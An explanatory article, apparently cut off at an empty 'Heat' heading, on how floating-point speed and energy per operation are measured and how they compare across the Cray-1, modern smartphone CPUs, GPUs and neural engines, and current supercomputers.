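# Floating-point speed and energy efficiency from the Cray-1 to smartphones and AI data centers

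## How speed and energy per operation are measured

Scientific simulation, computer graphics and artificial intelligence all run largely on additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers, which are stored in a form resembling scientific notation. Engineers rate a computer by how many of these operations it completes each second and how much energy each one uses. At peak, a recent phone is roughly ten thousand times faster than the Cray-1 supercomputer of 1976. It draws roughly a ten-thousandth of the power, so it uses something like a hundred-millionth of the energy per operation.

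### Operations, watts and joules

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction or multiplication of two floating-point numbers. Many chips multiply two numbers and add a third in a single instruction, which counts as two FLOP. Throughput is the number of FLOP a machine completes per second, written FLOP/s. The prefix giga means a billion, tera a trillion, peta a thousand trillion and exa a million trillion.

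The joule is the unit of energy, and a watt is one joule per second. A 1,000-watt heater therefore uses 1,000 joules every second, and in an hour it uses 3.6 million joules, the kilowatt-hour of an electricity bill. Energy efficiency is the number of FLOP a machine completes per joule. "FLOP/s per watt", the more common label, is the same quantity, because the "per second" cancels. Put the units side by side and an identity follows:

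throughput (FLOP/s) = power (joules per second) × energy efficiency (FLOP per joule)

The joules cancel on the right and leave FLOP per second. This follows from the units alone, so it holds for any machine, provided that all three numbers describe the same run. We can check it with LineShine, a Chinese system in Shenzhen that is the fastest on the current TOP500, a list that has ranked the world's 500 fastest computers twice a year since 1993. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives a power draw of 42.2 megawatts and an efficiency of 52.07 billion FLOP/s per watt. Their product is 2.197 exaFLOP/s, and the listed speed is 2.198. The reciprocal of the efficiency is the energy per FLOP, here about 19 trillionths of a joule.

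Two invented machines show how far speed and efficiency can part company.

| | Machine A | Machine B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 1 billion FLOP/s | 10 billion FLOP/s | 10 times |
| Power | 1,000 W | 100 W | one tenth |
| Energy efficiency | 1 million FLOP per joule | 100 million FLOP per joule | 100 times |
| Time for a trillion FLOP | 1,000 s | 100 s | one tenth |
| Energy for a trillion FLOP | 1 million joules | 10,000 joules | one hundredth |

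Machine B is ten times faster on a tenth of the power, so it is 100 times as efficient. A buyer can also get more speed by adding machines. A thousand copies of machine B would reach 10 trillion FLOP/s on 100 kilowatts, at the same efficiency as a single copy. In practice, they would lose a little efficiency because they have to exchange data over a network. The three most efficient supercomputers of June 2026 share one design, and TOP500 attributes their order to size, with smaller installations ahead, although the second is larger than the third.

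A faster machine is not always more efficient either. LineShine pushed El Capitan, an American machine, into second place for speed. El Capitan runs at 1.809 exaFLOP/s but is more efficient than LineShine, at 60.94 billion FLOP/s per watt.

### Number formats

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a significand. In binary, 6.5 is 110.1, or 1.101 × 2², so its sign is plus, its exponent is 2 and its significand is 1.101. Every number except zero and some extremely small values can be written with a significand that starts with 1, so the formats leave out that 1 and store one bit fewer than the significand contains. Engineers often call the significand, or just its stored part, the "mantissa". A longer exponent widens the range of sizes a format can represent, and a longer significand gives more digits.

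The number in FP64, FP32, FP16 and FP8 is the format's total number of bits. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) defines two versions of FP8. The table also includes bfloat16, a 16-bit format from Google.

| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits | Full significand | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1 | 11 | 52 | 53 | about 10³⁰⁸ |
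| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 24 | about 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 8 | about 10³⁸ |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 57,344 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 448 |

FP64 has about 16 decimal digits of precision, FP32 about 7 and FP16 about 3. FP8 is so coarse that in its E4M3 version, the values from 256 up to the maximum of 448 are 32 apart.

Neural networks, the programs behind current AI, can compute with FP8 numbers if the software handles their range carefully. *Shifted and Squeezed 8-bit Floating Point format for Low-Precision Training* (2020) reports that an image classifier that scored 93.0% in FP32 on a ten-category test fell to 11.5%, about what guessing would give, after a direct switch to FP8. When the researchers multiplied the training signal by a constant, so that small values no longer dropped out of FP8's range, the score returned to 92.9%.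 Micikevicius and colleagues trained language models of up to 175 billion parameters with similar scaling and matched the results of 16-bit training. They rounded the inputs to FP8 values but did the arithmetic in a wider format, so the experiment tested only accuracy, not speed or energy.

Most simulations in fields such as fluid dynamics still depend on FP64, according to *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024). FP64 and FP8 operations are therefore not interchangeable, and a speed quoted without its precision is close to meaningless.

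### Why short significands are cheap

To multiply two floating-point numbers, a circuit combines the signs, adds the exponents and multiplies the significands. *A Survey on Approximate Multiplier Designs for Energy Efficiency* (2023) notes that multiplying the significands takes more energy and time than the other two steps. For this step, FP64 needs a 53-by-53-bit multiplier, which *Design and implementation of an out-of-order execution engine of floating-point arithmetic operations* (2021) describes as requiring a very large amount of hardware.

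A floating-point multiplier works like long multiplication on paper. It multiplies every bit of one significand by every bit of the other, then shifts the resulting rows and adds them up. Two n-bit significands require n² bit multiplications and about as many small additions. That makes 53² = 2,809 bit multiplications for FP64, 24² = 576 for FP32, 11² = 121 for FP16 and 8² = 64 for bfloat16. FP8 requires only 16 or 9, depending on the format. Going from FP64 to FP32, or from FP32 to FP16, halves the storage and shrinks the multiplier to about a fifth of its size.

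Google's chip designers report similar results from practice. In *BFloat16*, Wang and Kanwar (2019) report that a bfloat16 multiplier is about half the size of an FP16 multiplier and an eighth the size of an FP32 one, close to the half and ninth predicted by counting pairs of bits.

The square law covers only the multiplier. A chip also has to add the products and move data, and the size and energy of the circuits that do this grow more slowly with the number of bits. *Rethinking Numerical Representations for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) finds that the size and energy of a whole arithmetic unit typically shrink in proportion to the number of bits rather than to its square. The chips that Google describes multiply in bfloat16 but keep the running total in FP32.

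Chip specifications also depart from the square law because designers decide how much silicon to give each format. NVIDIA's H200 accelerator has a peak of 67 trillion FLOP/s in FP64 and 989 trillion in FP16, about 15 times as much, according to figures collected by Dongarra and colleagues. Its successor, the B200, has peaks of 40 trillion and 2,250 trillion, a ratio of 56. The ratio nearly quadrupled in one generation because NVIDIA devoted more of the chip to things other than FP64, not because FP64 multipliers became that much harder to build.

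### Peak and sustained throughput

Peak throughput is calculated rather than measured, by multiplying the number of operations a machine's arithmetic units can finish in one clock cycle by the number of cycles per second. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of the Itanium 2, an Intel server processor that could complete 4 FLOP per cycle at 1.5 billion cycles per second, for a peak of 6 billion FLOP/s. The same page calls peak a sort of "speed of light" for the computer, a rate that the manufacturer guarantees no program will exceed.

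Sustained throughput is the rate a real program achieves, and utilization is that rate as a share of peak. Sustained throughput falls short of peak largely because the arithmetic units have to wait for data. The B200 can read 8 trillion bytes per second from its main memory, which is a trillion FP64 numbers at 8 bytes each. Its arithmetic units can perform 40 trillion FP64 operations per second, so a program that does fewer than about 40 operations on each number it fetches leaves some of the units idle.

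The standard test of sustained throughput is Linpack, which times a computer while it solves a dense system of n linear equations in n unknowns, where every unknown appears in every equation. The program follows the elimination method taught in schools. It uses one equation to remove one unknown from all the other equations, repeats this with the smaller system that remains, then works backwards to recover the unknowns. When m unknowns are left, an elimination step updates about m² numbers with one multiplication and one subtraction each, or about 2m² FLOP. The total over all steps is about ⅔n³ FLOP, or about 667 billion for 10,000 unknowns. Dividing the total by the running time gives the speed.

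This works only if the operation count stays fixed. Strassen's method multiplies matrices with fewer operations, so a machine using it would get credit for FLOP it never performed. The rules in TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* exclude it. They also exclude programs that find a rough answer in low precision and then refine it, and programs that imitate FP64 with integer arithmetic.

Large Linpack problems make it easier for a computer to reach high speeds because, for n unknowns, the data grow with n² and the work with n³, so there is plenty of arithmetic for every number fetched. HPL, the version for large machines, lets the operator choose the problem size, and TOP500 suggests filling about 80% of memory. The original 1979 benchmark had 100 unknowns and used a Fortran program that nobody could alter, even the comments. Old and new Linpack scores may therefore come from quite different tests.

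A computer's measured speed depends heavily on the test, as LineShine's results show. LineShine, which still ranked first in TOP500's November list (TOP500, 2026), has a peak FP64 speed of 2.736 exaFLOP/s and reaches 2.198 exaFLOP/s on HPL, or 80% of peak. On HPCG, a benchmark that resembles simulations in which the processor must keep fetching scattered numbers from memory, it reaches 0.022 exaFLOP/s, less than 1% of peak. On a mixed-precision version of Linpack, which does part of the work in shorter formats, it reaches 7.92 exaFLOP/s, well above its FP64 peak.

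### Which watts count

Energy efficiency depends on the power boundary, meaning which equipment the power measurement includes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip delivers 10 trillion FLOP/s on 500 watts, that its whole server draws 1,000 watts with memory, fans and power supply, and that the building uses 1,250 watts per server including cooling. For the same calculations, the efficiency is then 20 billion FLOP per joule for the chip, 10 billion for the server and 8 billion for the building. Comparing one system's chip with another's whole computer can easily mislead by a factor of two.

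TOP500's *Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Power Measurement Methodology* defines which parts of a supercomputer count toward its measured power. The strictest level includes the computing nodes, the network between them, any storage the program uses, power-conversion losses inside the machine, and internal fans or liquid cooling, but not the building's cooling plant. The lowest level requires only the computing nodes and the network, and lets the operator meter a sample of the nodes and scale up. Supercomputer efficiency figures are therefore somewhat imprecise, and the methodology also accepts meter errors of up to 5% at the lowest level and 1% at the strictest.

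Rated power is the maximum that a manufacturer specifies, which engineers need to choose cables and cooling. A machine's actual draw depends on its workload and is usually lower. Under the TOP500 methodology, operators may use rated figures only as an upper bound for parts they cannot meter. Power draw can also change within a single HPL run. On one machine it fell by about 8% as the unsolved part of the system of equations shrank. The rules therefore require operators to measure power and speed over the same period.

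An operator can also change a chip's power draw and efficiency by changing its settings. In preliminary HPL tests reported by Dongarra and colleagues, a B200 set for speed ran at 34.5 trillion FLOP/s with an efficiency of 41.7 billion FLOP/s per watt. When set for efficiency, it ran at 23.1 trillion FLOP/s and 51.4 billion FLOP/s per watt. Dividing speed by efficiency gives a power draw of about 830 watts at the first setting and 450 watts at the second, so the second setting reduced speed by a third and power by nearly half. Pairing the higher speed with the lower wattage would give 77 billion FLOP/s per watt, an efficiency the chip reached at neither setting.

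### Growth rates and doubling times

A ratio between two machines says little about the pace of progress until it comes with the years between them. If a quantity grows R-fold over N years, its average yearly growth factor g is the Nth root of R. After T years at that rate the quantity is g^T times as large. Setting g^T equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln g

A quantity that grows by a factor of 1.4 a year doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.4 = 0.693 / 0.336, or about 2.1 years. If machine B came out ten years after machine A and is ten times as fast and a hundred times as efficient, speed doubled about every 3 years and efficiency about every 1.5 years.

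Throughput is power times efficiency, so its growth factor is the product of theirs. If efficiency grows by a factor of 1.4 a year and operators' power use by a factor of 1.5, throughput grows by a factor of 1.4 × 1.5 = 2.1 a year. This is a rise of 110%, whereas adding the two percentages would give only 90%. The natural logarithms of the growth factors do add (0.336 + 0.405 ≈ 0.742), so about 45% of the growth can be attributed to efficiency and 55% to higher power use. For the same reason, the reciprocals of the doubling times add. Efficiency doubles every 2.1 years and power every 1.7, so throughput doubles in a little over 11 months.

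In the early 2010s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted a supercomputer that would reach one exaFLOP/s on 20 megawatts. Subramaniam, Saunders and colleagues calculated in *Trends in Energy-Efficient Computing* that this required 56.8 times the performance of the day on 2.4 times the power. Efficiency therefore had to rise by a factor of 56.8 / 2.4, or about 24, which is 78% of the performance gain on a logarithmic scale. They thought this looked unachievable on the trend of the time. The German supercomputer JUPITER Booster now sustains 1.0 exaFLOP/s on 15.79 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*.

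## The Cray-1, 1976

Seymour Cray designed the Cray-1 at Cray Research, which he founded after leaving the computer maker Control Data. The first machine went to Los Alamos National Laboratory in 1976 for a six-month trial. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Cray-1 Supercomputer*, it was the world's fastest computer until 1982. Its peak speed was 160 million FLOP/s (MFLOP/s), but most programs ran far slower, some at about 1 MFLOP/s. Energy per FLOP is power divided by speed, so it varies by a factor of more than 100 depending on which speed is used.

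### Vector registers, pipelines and chaining

An ordinary computer of the 1970s multiplied two lists of numbers by fetching and decoding a new instruction for each pair. The Cray-1 could multiply up to 64 pairs with one instruction. Lists handled this way are called vectors, and the Cray-1 held them in eight vector registers, small, fast stores inside the processor that each held 64 numbers of 64 bits. A program loaded vectors from memory into these registers, computed from register to register, and wrote only the results it needed back to memory.

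Earlier vector machines, such as Control Data's STAR-100, streamed numbers from memory through the arithmetic units and straight back to memory. Starting a stream took so long that the STAR-100 needed vectors of about 100 elements to compete with scalar processing, which handles one number at a time. On the Cray-1, vector mode became faster than scalar mode at between two and four elements. In his patent on the design, *Computer vector register processing*, Cray (1978) credits the vector registers with reducing the delay of moving data to and from memory.

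The arithmetic units were pipelined. The multiplier split its work into seven stages of one clock cycle each, and the adder into six. Each pair of numbers moved forward one stage per cycle, so a new pair could enter every cycle. The first of 64 products took 7 cycles and the other 63 followed at one per cycle, for a total of 70 cycles. A multiplier that finished each pair before accepting the next would have needed 448 cycles.

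Scientific programs often multiply and then add, as in computing y + t·x for every element of two vectors x and y. Chaining let the Cray-1 feed each product into the adder while the multiplier was still working on the rest of the vector. Multiplication took 7 cycles, passing the product to the adder took 2, and addition took 6, so the first sum appeared after 15 cycles and the last after 78. Without chaining, the additions could not have started until all 64 products were ready, and the job would have taken about 141 cycles. For these 128 FLOP, chaining raised the speed from about 73 to 131 MFLOP/s.

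According to Cray Research's *CRAY-1 Computer System Hardware Reference Manual* (1977), the hardware chained operations automatically, although programmers could reorder their code to create more opportunities for chaining. When a multiplication fed an addition, the first product was available for chaining during only one cycle, the "chain slot". An addition that missed it had to wait until the multiplication had finished.

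Once a chained multiply and add were both running, each unit delivered one result per cycle. A cycle lasted 12.5 nanoseconds, so the Cray-1 ran at 80 million cycles per second and had a peak speed of 160 MFLOP/s, assuming equal numbers of additions and multiplications. Roy Longbottom, who had tested Cray-1s for the British government, gives a lower maximum of 122 MFLOP/s for the mix of operations in one of his own test programs (*Cray 1 Supercomputer Performance Comparisons With Home Computers Phones and Tablets*, 2022).

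*CRAY-1 Computer Technology* (Kolodzey, 1981) lists 138 MFLOP/s, and 250 MFLOP/s in bursts, for the Cray-1S, a later version with the same clock and more memory. Additions and multiplications alone cannot reach 250 MFLOP/s, so the burst figure probably includes results from a third floating-point unit. This unit produced approximate reciprocals as a first step towards division, because the Cray-1 had no divider. Three units delivering a result every cycle would give 240 MFLOP/s, which was probably rounded up. The burst figure is therefore not comparable with a peak that counts only additions and multiplications.

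The Cray-1's 64-bit format had 15 exponent bits and a 48-bit significand, compared with 11 and 53 bits in today's FP64. The shorter significand gave about 14 decimal digits of precision instead of 16. The number of bit multiplications grows with the square of the significand's width, so multiplying two 48-bit significands takes about 18% fewer than multiplying two 53-bit ones.

### Memory, cooling, power and price

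The largest memory held 1,048,576 words of 64 bits, or about 8.4 megabytes, plus eight check bits per word for correcting errors. Each memory bank needed four cycles between requests, so Cray spread consecutive words over 16 banks, which let memory deliver one word to the vector registers every cycle. The memory used fast chips that stored only 1,024 bits each, so a full memory required 73,728 of them. Memory filled 1,152 of the machine's 1,662 circuit modules.

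Signals had to cross the machine within a few nanoseconds, so Cray arranged the twelve columns of circuits in a three-quarter circle about 1.4 meters across. The padded bench around the base hid the power supplies. This tight packing of the circuits concentrated the heat, and the engineers took a year and a half to make a good cooling bar. Each module had two circuit boards mounted back to back on a copper plate, which carried heat to aluminum bars at its edges. Freon running through steel tubes in the bars took the heat away. The design kept the chip cases at or below 54°C with refrigerant at 21°C.

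According to Cray Research, the mainframe used approximately 115 kilowatts with the largest memory. The company also gives an average of 49 watts per module, or 81 kilowatts for all 1,662. Most of the remaining 34 kilowatts presumably became heat in the power supplies under the bench. The 115 kilowatts therefore include the processor, its memory and the power conversion inside the cabinet.

They exclude the compressors, which stood outside the computer room, and the losses in the motor generators that converted the incoming power for the machine. They also exclude the disks, a maintenance minicomputer, and the separate front-end computer that passed jobs to the Cray-1. The manual's 150-kilowatt figure for a motor generator is its capacity, not the machine's consumption.

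The two compressors were 20-ton units, which together could remove about 140 kilowatts of heat, at about 3.5 kilowatts per ton. If they moved three joules of heat for each joule of electricity, a plausible ratio for such equipment, cooling the mainframe took about another 38 kilowatts. Including this would raise the total to just over 150 kilowatts and add a third to every energy figure below.

Prices also depend on the equipment. Longbottom gives $7 million in 1978, while a blog post, *Comparing an iPhone to the "first" supercomputer* (2016), gives $9 million in 1979. The US National Center for Atmospheric Research paid $8.86 million for its machine in 1977, including about $1 million for disks.

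### The Livermore Loops

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, assembled a benchmark from short loops typical of its Fortran programs. The version Longbottom uses times 24 of these Livermore Loops separately. He lists the Cray-1 at 1.2 MFLOP/s on the slowest loop, 82.1 on the fastest, and 11.9 on average.

Vectors account for much of this spread. In the company's 1977 timings, a Fortran loop computing B × C + D took 52 cycles per result in scalar mode, or 3.1 MFLOP/s. In vector mode, it took 5 cycles per result on vectors of 1,000 elements, or 32 MFLOP/s. On vectors of ten elements, start-up time cut that to about 13 MFLOP/s, and for a single element, vector mode was slower than scalar mode. The early compiler could not vectorize loops that contained a branch, so those loops ran in scalar mode.

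The average of 11.9 MFLOP/s is a geometric mean, the 24th root of the product of 24 speeds. A geometric mean keeps a few very fast loops from dominating the average, but it doesn't measure how fast a whole program runs. Suppose a program does half its operations at 82.1 MFLOP/s and half at 1.2. The geometric mean of the two speeds is 9.9 MFLOP/s, but the whole program runs at 2.4 because it spends nearly all its time in the slow half. The geometric mean therefore greatly understates the effect of slow loops on a laboratory's total computing time.

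Comparing Livermore scores from different manufacturers also requires some caution. In a user guide, the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC, 1990) warned that computer makers sometimes tuned their compilers to particular loops to inflate their ratings.

### Why the Linpack scores differ

Longbottom gives 27 MFLOP/s for the Cray-1 on Linpack, the equation-solving benchmark, while the 2016 blog post gives 3.4 without naming a compiler or problem size. A timeline on Netlib, an online library of numerical software, lists the Cray-1 at 4 MFLOP/s in 1979, 12 in 1983 and 27 in 1989. The lower score therefore fits the machine's early years, and the higher one fits the compilers of a decade later.

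The original test, with 100 unknowns, spends most of its time on the y + t·x loop described above. Its programmers had "unrolled" the loop, writing out several steps in each pass, which saves overhead on scalar machines. Dongarra, Luszczek and Petitet (2002) explain in *The LINPACK Benchmark* that unrolling slows vector machines because it prevents the compiler from recognizing a vector operation. The Cray-1 probably worked through the loop one element at a time, since its score of 3.4 MFLOP/s is close to the 3.1 MFLOP/s of scalar mode in the company's timings.

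In the mid-1980s, Dongarra's *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software* listed the Cray-1S at 12 MFLOP/s on a system of 100 linear equations, with all the code in Fortran and the loops rolled back into their simple form. With the inner loops hand-written in assembly language, it reached 23 MFLOP/s.

Memory transfers limited the speed of even good code on this test. For each element, the machine had to load x, load y and store the new y, which made three transfers for two FLOP. At one transfer per cycle, the 80 MHz Cray-1 could reach at most 80 × 2/3, or about 53 MFLOP/s, before any start-up delay. With only 100 unknowns, the vectors also shrink from 99 elements to 1 as the elimination proceeds, and start-up takes much of the time for the short ones.

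Dongarra also ran a rearranged program on 300 unknowns. It did the same number of operations but kept partial results in the vector registers, so it needed fewer memory transfers per FLOP. The Cray-1S reached 66 MFLOP/s in Fortran and 76 with one hand-coded routine, both above the ceiling for the original loop. The Cray-1M reached 69 and 83. Dongarra and others found that the compiled code made the Cray-1S miss a chain slot, while the Cray-1M's slower memory happened to deliver data in time to catch it.

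### Energy per FLOP

The Cray-1's power draw hardly depended on the program, so it is reasonable to divide the same 115 kilowatts by each of these speeds. A logic gate sent out both its result and the inverse on two lines, each ending in a resistor. When the signal changed, current shifted from one line to the other and the total stayed about the same. Cray Research designed the power supplies for a constant load. Energy per FLOP was therefore almost exactly inversely proportional to a program's speed.

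| Measurement | Speed (MFLOP/s) | Share of peak | Energy per FLOP (millijoules) | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 160 | 100% | 0.72 | 1,390 |
| Livermore Loops, fastest | 82.1 | 51% | 1.4 | 710 |
| Linpack, 300 unknowns, one hand-coded routine (Cray-1S) | 76 | 48% | 1.5 | 660 |
| Linpack, 100 unknowns, 1989 | 27 | 17% | 4.3 | 230 |
| Linpack, 100 unknowns, all Fortran, mid-1980s (Cray-1S) | 12 | 7.5% | 9.6 | 100 |
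| Livermore Loops, average | 11.9 | 7.4% | 9.7 | 100 |
| Linpack, 2016 blog post | 3.4 | 2.1% | 34 | 30 |
| Livermore Loops, slowest | 1.2 | 0.75% | 96 | 10 |

The Cray-1S rows use 115 kilowatts for consistency. Kolodzey gives 130 kilowatts for the Cray-1S with four million words of memory, which would raise the energy figures in those rows by 13%. Solving 100 equations takes about 687,000 FLOP. At 27 MFLOP/s, the Cray-1 finished in 25 milliseconds and used about 2,900 joules. At 3.4 MFLOP/s, the same problem took about 200 milliseconds and 23,000 joules.

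The peak figure of 0.7 millijoules per floating-point operation should be compared with another machine's peak, since it depends only on the hardware and not on the compiler. It is much too low as an estimate of the energy that users' programs consumed per operation. The Livermore average of about 10 millijoules is a better guide, at least for a laboratory with a mixture of vector and scalar code, though a job dominated by scalar loops would have used several times more.

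The Cray-1's Linpack score of 27 MFLOP/s, or 4 millijoules per operation, is best compared with other machines' scores on the same 100-unknown test. It is a poor match for a modern HPL score, because HPL operators choose a huge problem and tune the software. The run with 300 unknowns is more like an HPL run, although its problem is still tiny by comparison. The 3.4 MFLOP/s score seems to reflect mainly how badly an early compiler handled one unrolled loop. Using it as the Cray-1's Linpack speed makes a later computer look about eight times better than using the 27 MFLOP/s score from 1989.

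## The smartphone

A phone does almost all its arithmetic on a system on a chip, a single chip that combines several kinds of processor with shared memory. Three kinds do large amounts of floating-point work. The CPU cores run ordinary programs. The GPU, or graphics processing unit, draws the screen and handles other jobs that can be split into thousands of identical pieces. The NPU, or neural processing unit, which Apple calls the Neural Engine, runs neural networks. Apple's *iPhone 18 Pro Technical Specifications* lists six CPU cores, seven GPU cores and 32 Neural Engine cores for the A20 Pro, the chip in Apple's newest phones.

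A phone's CPU, GPU and neural engine have different peaks in different precisions, so no single FLOP/s figure describes the phone. Apple (2026) gave only percentages relative to the previous chip when it announced the A20 Pro in September. Independent programmers have timed some earlier phones. The most useful energy measurements come from Apple's M-series chips, which go into Macs and iPads but contain CPU, GPU and neural-engine cores of the same design family as the iPhone's.

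### CPU cores

Phone CPUs support FP64 and FP32, and recent ones also support FP16. Their vector instructions usually work on 128 bits at once, enough for two FP64 numbers or four FP32 numbers. Longbottom tested a mid-priced 2021 phone whose Kryo 570 processor is based on ARM's Cortex-A77 design. A Cortex-A77 core can start two vector multiply-adds per cycle, so at 2 GHz its peak is 32 billion FLOP/s (GFLOP/s) in FP32 and 16 GFLOP/s in FP64.

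On one core, the phone averaged 1,468 MFLOP/s (9% of peak) on the Livermore Loops and reached 1,986 MFLOP/s (12% of peak) on Linpack with 100 unknowns, both in FP64. Speeds on the individual loops ranged from 514 to 1,620 MFLOP/s, a far narrower spread than the Cray-1's.

Longbottom also wrote a program to get closer to the maximum. It performs up to 32 FP32 additions, subtractions and multiplications on every number in a list. One core reached 12.2 GFLOP/s. All eight reached 35.7 GFLOP/s, only 2.9 times as much. A monitoring app showed six cores running at 1.8 GHz and the other two at less than 0.8 GHz. Those two were probably the phone's fast cores, slowed to limit the chip's power.

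Tablets from 2012 show how much floating-point speed depended on software. The first with an 800 MHz Cortex-A9 processor scored 20 MFLOP/s on the Livermore Loops and 11 on Linpack, where the Cray-1 scored 27. In a later test, the same processor design at the same clock speed scored 115 and 101, about six and nine times as much, so that test must have used the floating-point hardware much better.

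Apple's recent CPUs also have a matrix unit beside the ordinary cores. In *Apple vs. Oranges*, Hübner, Hu and colleagues (2025) multiplied square FP32 matrices with 32 to 16,384 rows on four Apple computers, one for each chip from the M1 to the M4. With Apple's library, which they assume used the matrix unit, the CPUs reached from 0.90 trillion FLOP/s (TFLOP/s) on the M1 to 1.49 TFLOP/s on the M4. Apple has since added neural accelerators to all six CPU cores of the A20 Pro, according to TechSpot.

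### GPU

Apple's GPUs compute in FP32 and FP16 but have no FP64 hardware, so programs that need FP64 must emulate it in software or run on the CPU. Each GPU core has 128 units that can each multiply and add in one cycle, for a total of 256 FP32 operations per cycle. The iPhone 17 has five such cores, so it can perform 1,280 per cycle.

BGR's *How Does An '80s Supercomputer Compare To A Modern iPhone?* puts that phone at 2,073.6 GFLOP/s, citing the specification site NanoReview. This is exactly 1,280 operations per cycle times 1.62 billion cycles per second, so it is almost certainly a calculated peak. The clock speed also looks slightly too high. Zakharko (2025), in *Investigating the GPU Neural Accelerators on Apple A19/M5*, measured 1,880 GFLOP/s on an iPhone 17 running a long chain of multiply-adds, which implies a clock of about 1.46 GHz. The true clock could be slightly higher if the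 GPU fell short of its peak during the test. The Pro version of the chip reportedly runs about 10% faster, which would fit the 1.62 GHz figure.

In FP16, the same GPU reached 3,200 GFLOP/s with ordinary instructions and about 7,500 with matrix instructions. Apple had added a matrix unit to each GPU core that year. Zakharko infers from the timings and from an Apple patent that the unit computes many short dot products at once. A dot product multiplies pairs of numbers and adds up the results, and each entry of a matrix product is a dot product. Each core appears to complete 512 multiply-adds, or 1,024 FLOP, per cycle, which gives 7.5 TFLOP/s for five cores at 1.46 GHz.

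Zakharko designed the test to find the hardware's limit. The program reused the same small matrices from fast memory inside the GPU, and Zakharko kept the best of several runs. The phone was outdoors on a cold autumn evening, although Zakharko suspected this made no difference.

Programs that have to fetch their data run more slowly. In the KTH group's tests, the GPUs reached 1.36 TFLOP/s on the M1, 2.24 on the M2, 2.47 on the M3 and 2.9 on the M4, or 52% to 70% of the peaks the group lists. Software matters at least as much on Android phones. In *Enabling On-Device Smartphone GPU based Training* (2022), a simple matrix-multiplication program ran at 5, 10 and 15 GFLOP/s on the GPUs of three OnePlus phones, slower than on their CPUs. After the researchers rewrote it, it ran at 25, 40 and 70 GFLOP/s.

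The A20 Pro's peak speed can only be estimated. The six GPU cores in the top version of its predecessor, the A19 Pro, would peak at roughly 2.5 TFLOP/s in FP32 at about 1.6 GHz. Seven cores at the same clock would reach 2.9. Apple claims graphics up to 40% faster than the A19 Pro's, and the hardware review site Notebookcheck found the same gain in an early Geekbench result (64,069 points against 45,683). If the whole gain came from arithmetic, the peak would be about 3.5 TFLOP/s. Some of it probably came from the chip's faster memory, so the real figure may well be between 2.9 and 3.5. Apple also says the new accelerators double the speed of FP8 arithmetic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple A20 Pro powers iPhone Duo, 18 Pro*.

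### Neural engine

Apple documents very little about its neural engine. Apps reach it through Core ML, a software framework that divides a neural network among the CPU, GPU and neural engine without reporting which one ran each part. For *Apple Neural Engine* (2026), Bryngelson reverse-engineered the software layers beneath Core ML and sent work to the engine directly. Bryngelson timed only M1 and M5 computer chips. For the iPhone chips from the A11 to the A18, Bryngelson decoded the instructions that Apple's compiler generates and predicted the performance.

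On the M1 Max, the engine reached about 12 TFLOP/s in FP16. Starting any job takes at least 0.23 milliseconds, so Bryngelson separated this fixed delay from the time spent on arithmetic. At full speed, the engine could complete about 2.8 billion FLOP in that time, so a network that needs less work takes longer to start than to compute.

The engine multiplies only in FP16. It accepts numbers marked as FP32 but rounds them to FP16 first. It keeps running totals in a wider format, which Bryngelson showed by having it add about 16,000 ones and getting the exact answer. An FP16 total would have stopped at 2,048, because FP16's 11-bit significand cannot represent 2,049 and the sum rounds back down.

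On a convolution, the filtering operation central to many image-recognition networks, the engine was 3.8 times as fast as the same chip's GPU and nine times as energy-efficient. The GPU was faster at generating text, which depends mostly on moving data.

Manufacturers advertise neural engines in TOPS, trillions of operations per second. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) lists about 35 TOPS for the iPhone 16 Pro and 45 for Samsung's Galaxy S24 Ultra. These ratings usually count 8-bit integer operations, not floating-point operations. Bryngelson found that the M1's engine has twice as many lanes for 8-bit integers as for FP16. If the same holds for the iPhone 16 Pro, its engine would peak at about 17 TFLOP/s in FP16. The A20 Pro has 32 neural-engine cores, up from 16, and Apple says this doubles its AI processing power.

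### Energy per operation

Hübner and colleagues used powermetrics, a tool that comes with Apple's computers, to record power during their matrix multiplications. On all four chips, the best GPU program exceeded 200 GFLOP/s per watt in FP32. Bryngelson reports that the M1's neural engine uses 0.37 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP at its most efficient and about 0.5 in sustained work. None of these measurements comes from a phone.

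| Processor | Precision | Speed (TFLOP/s) | Efficiency (GFLOP/s per watt) | Energy per FLOP (picojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, M1 to M4, with Apple's library | FP32 | 0.90–1.49 | 200–270 | 3.7–5.0 |
| GPU, M1 to M4, with Apple's library | FP32 | 1.36–2.9 | 210–460 | 2.2–4.8 |
| Neural engine, M1 generation | FP16 | about 12 | 2,000–2,700 | 0.37–0.5 |

Part of the neural engine's advantage comes from its shorter numbers, so the table doesn't show what the engine would save on equal terms.

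The power figures are also rough. Powermetrics estimates power in software, and Apple advises against using it to compare devices. The KTH group's readings cover only the CPU and GPU, not the whole computer. Bryngelson also relied on the device's own measurement tools. The KTH paper's numbers for the M4 are slightly inconsistent. Its GPU efficiency of 330 GFLOP/s per watt at 2.9 TFLOP/s implies a draw of about 9 watts, but the paper also gives about 20 watts at that speed, which would mean only 145 GFLOP/s per watt. The 20 watts may belong to a different program, because the M4 drew the most power when running a less efficient one.

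These figures are for well-tuned code. Two simpler GPU programs used about ten times as much energy per FLOP as Apple's library. Plain CPU loops achieved less than 1 GFLOP/s per watt, so they used over 200 times as much energy per FLOP as the library did on the same CPUs.

### Heat

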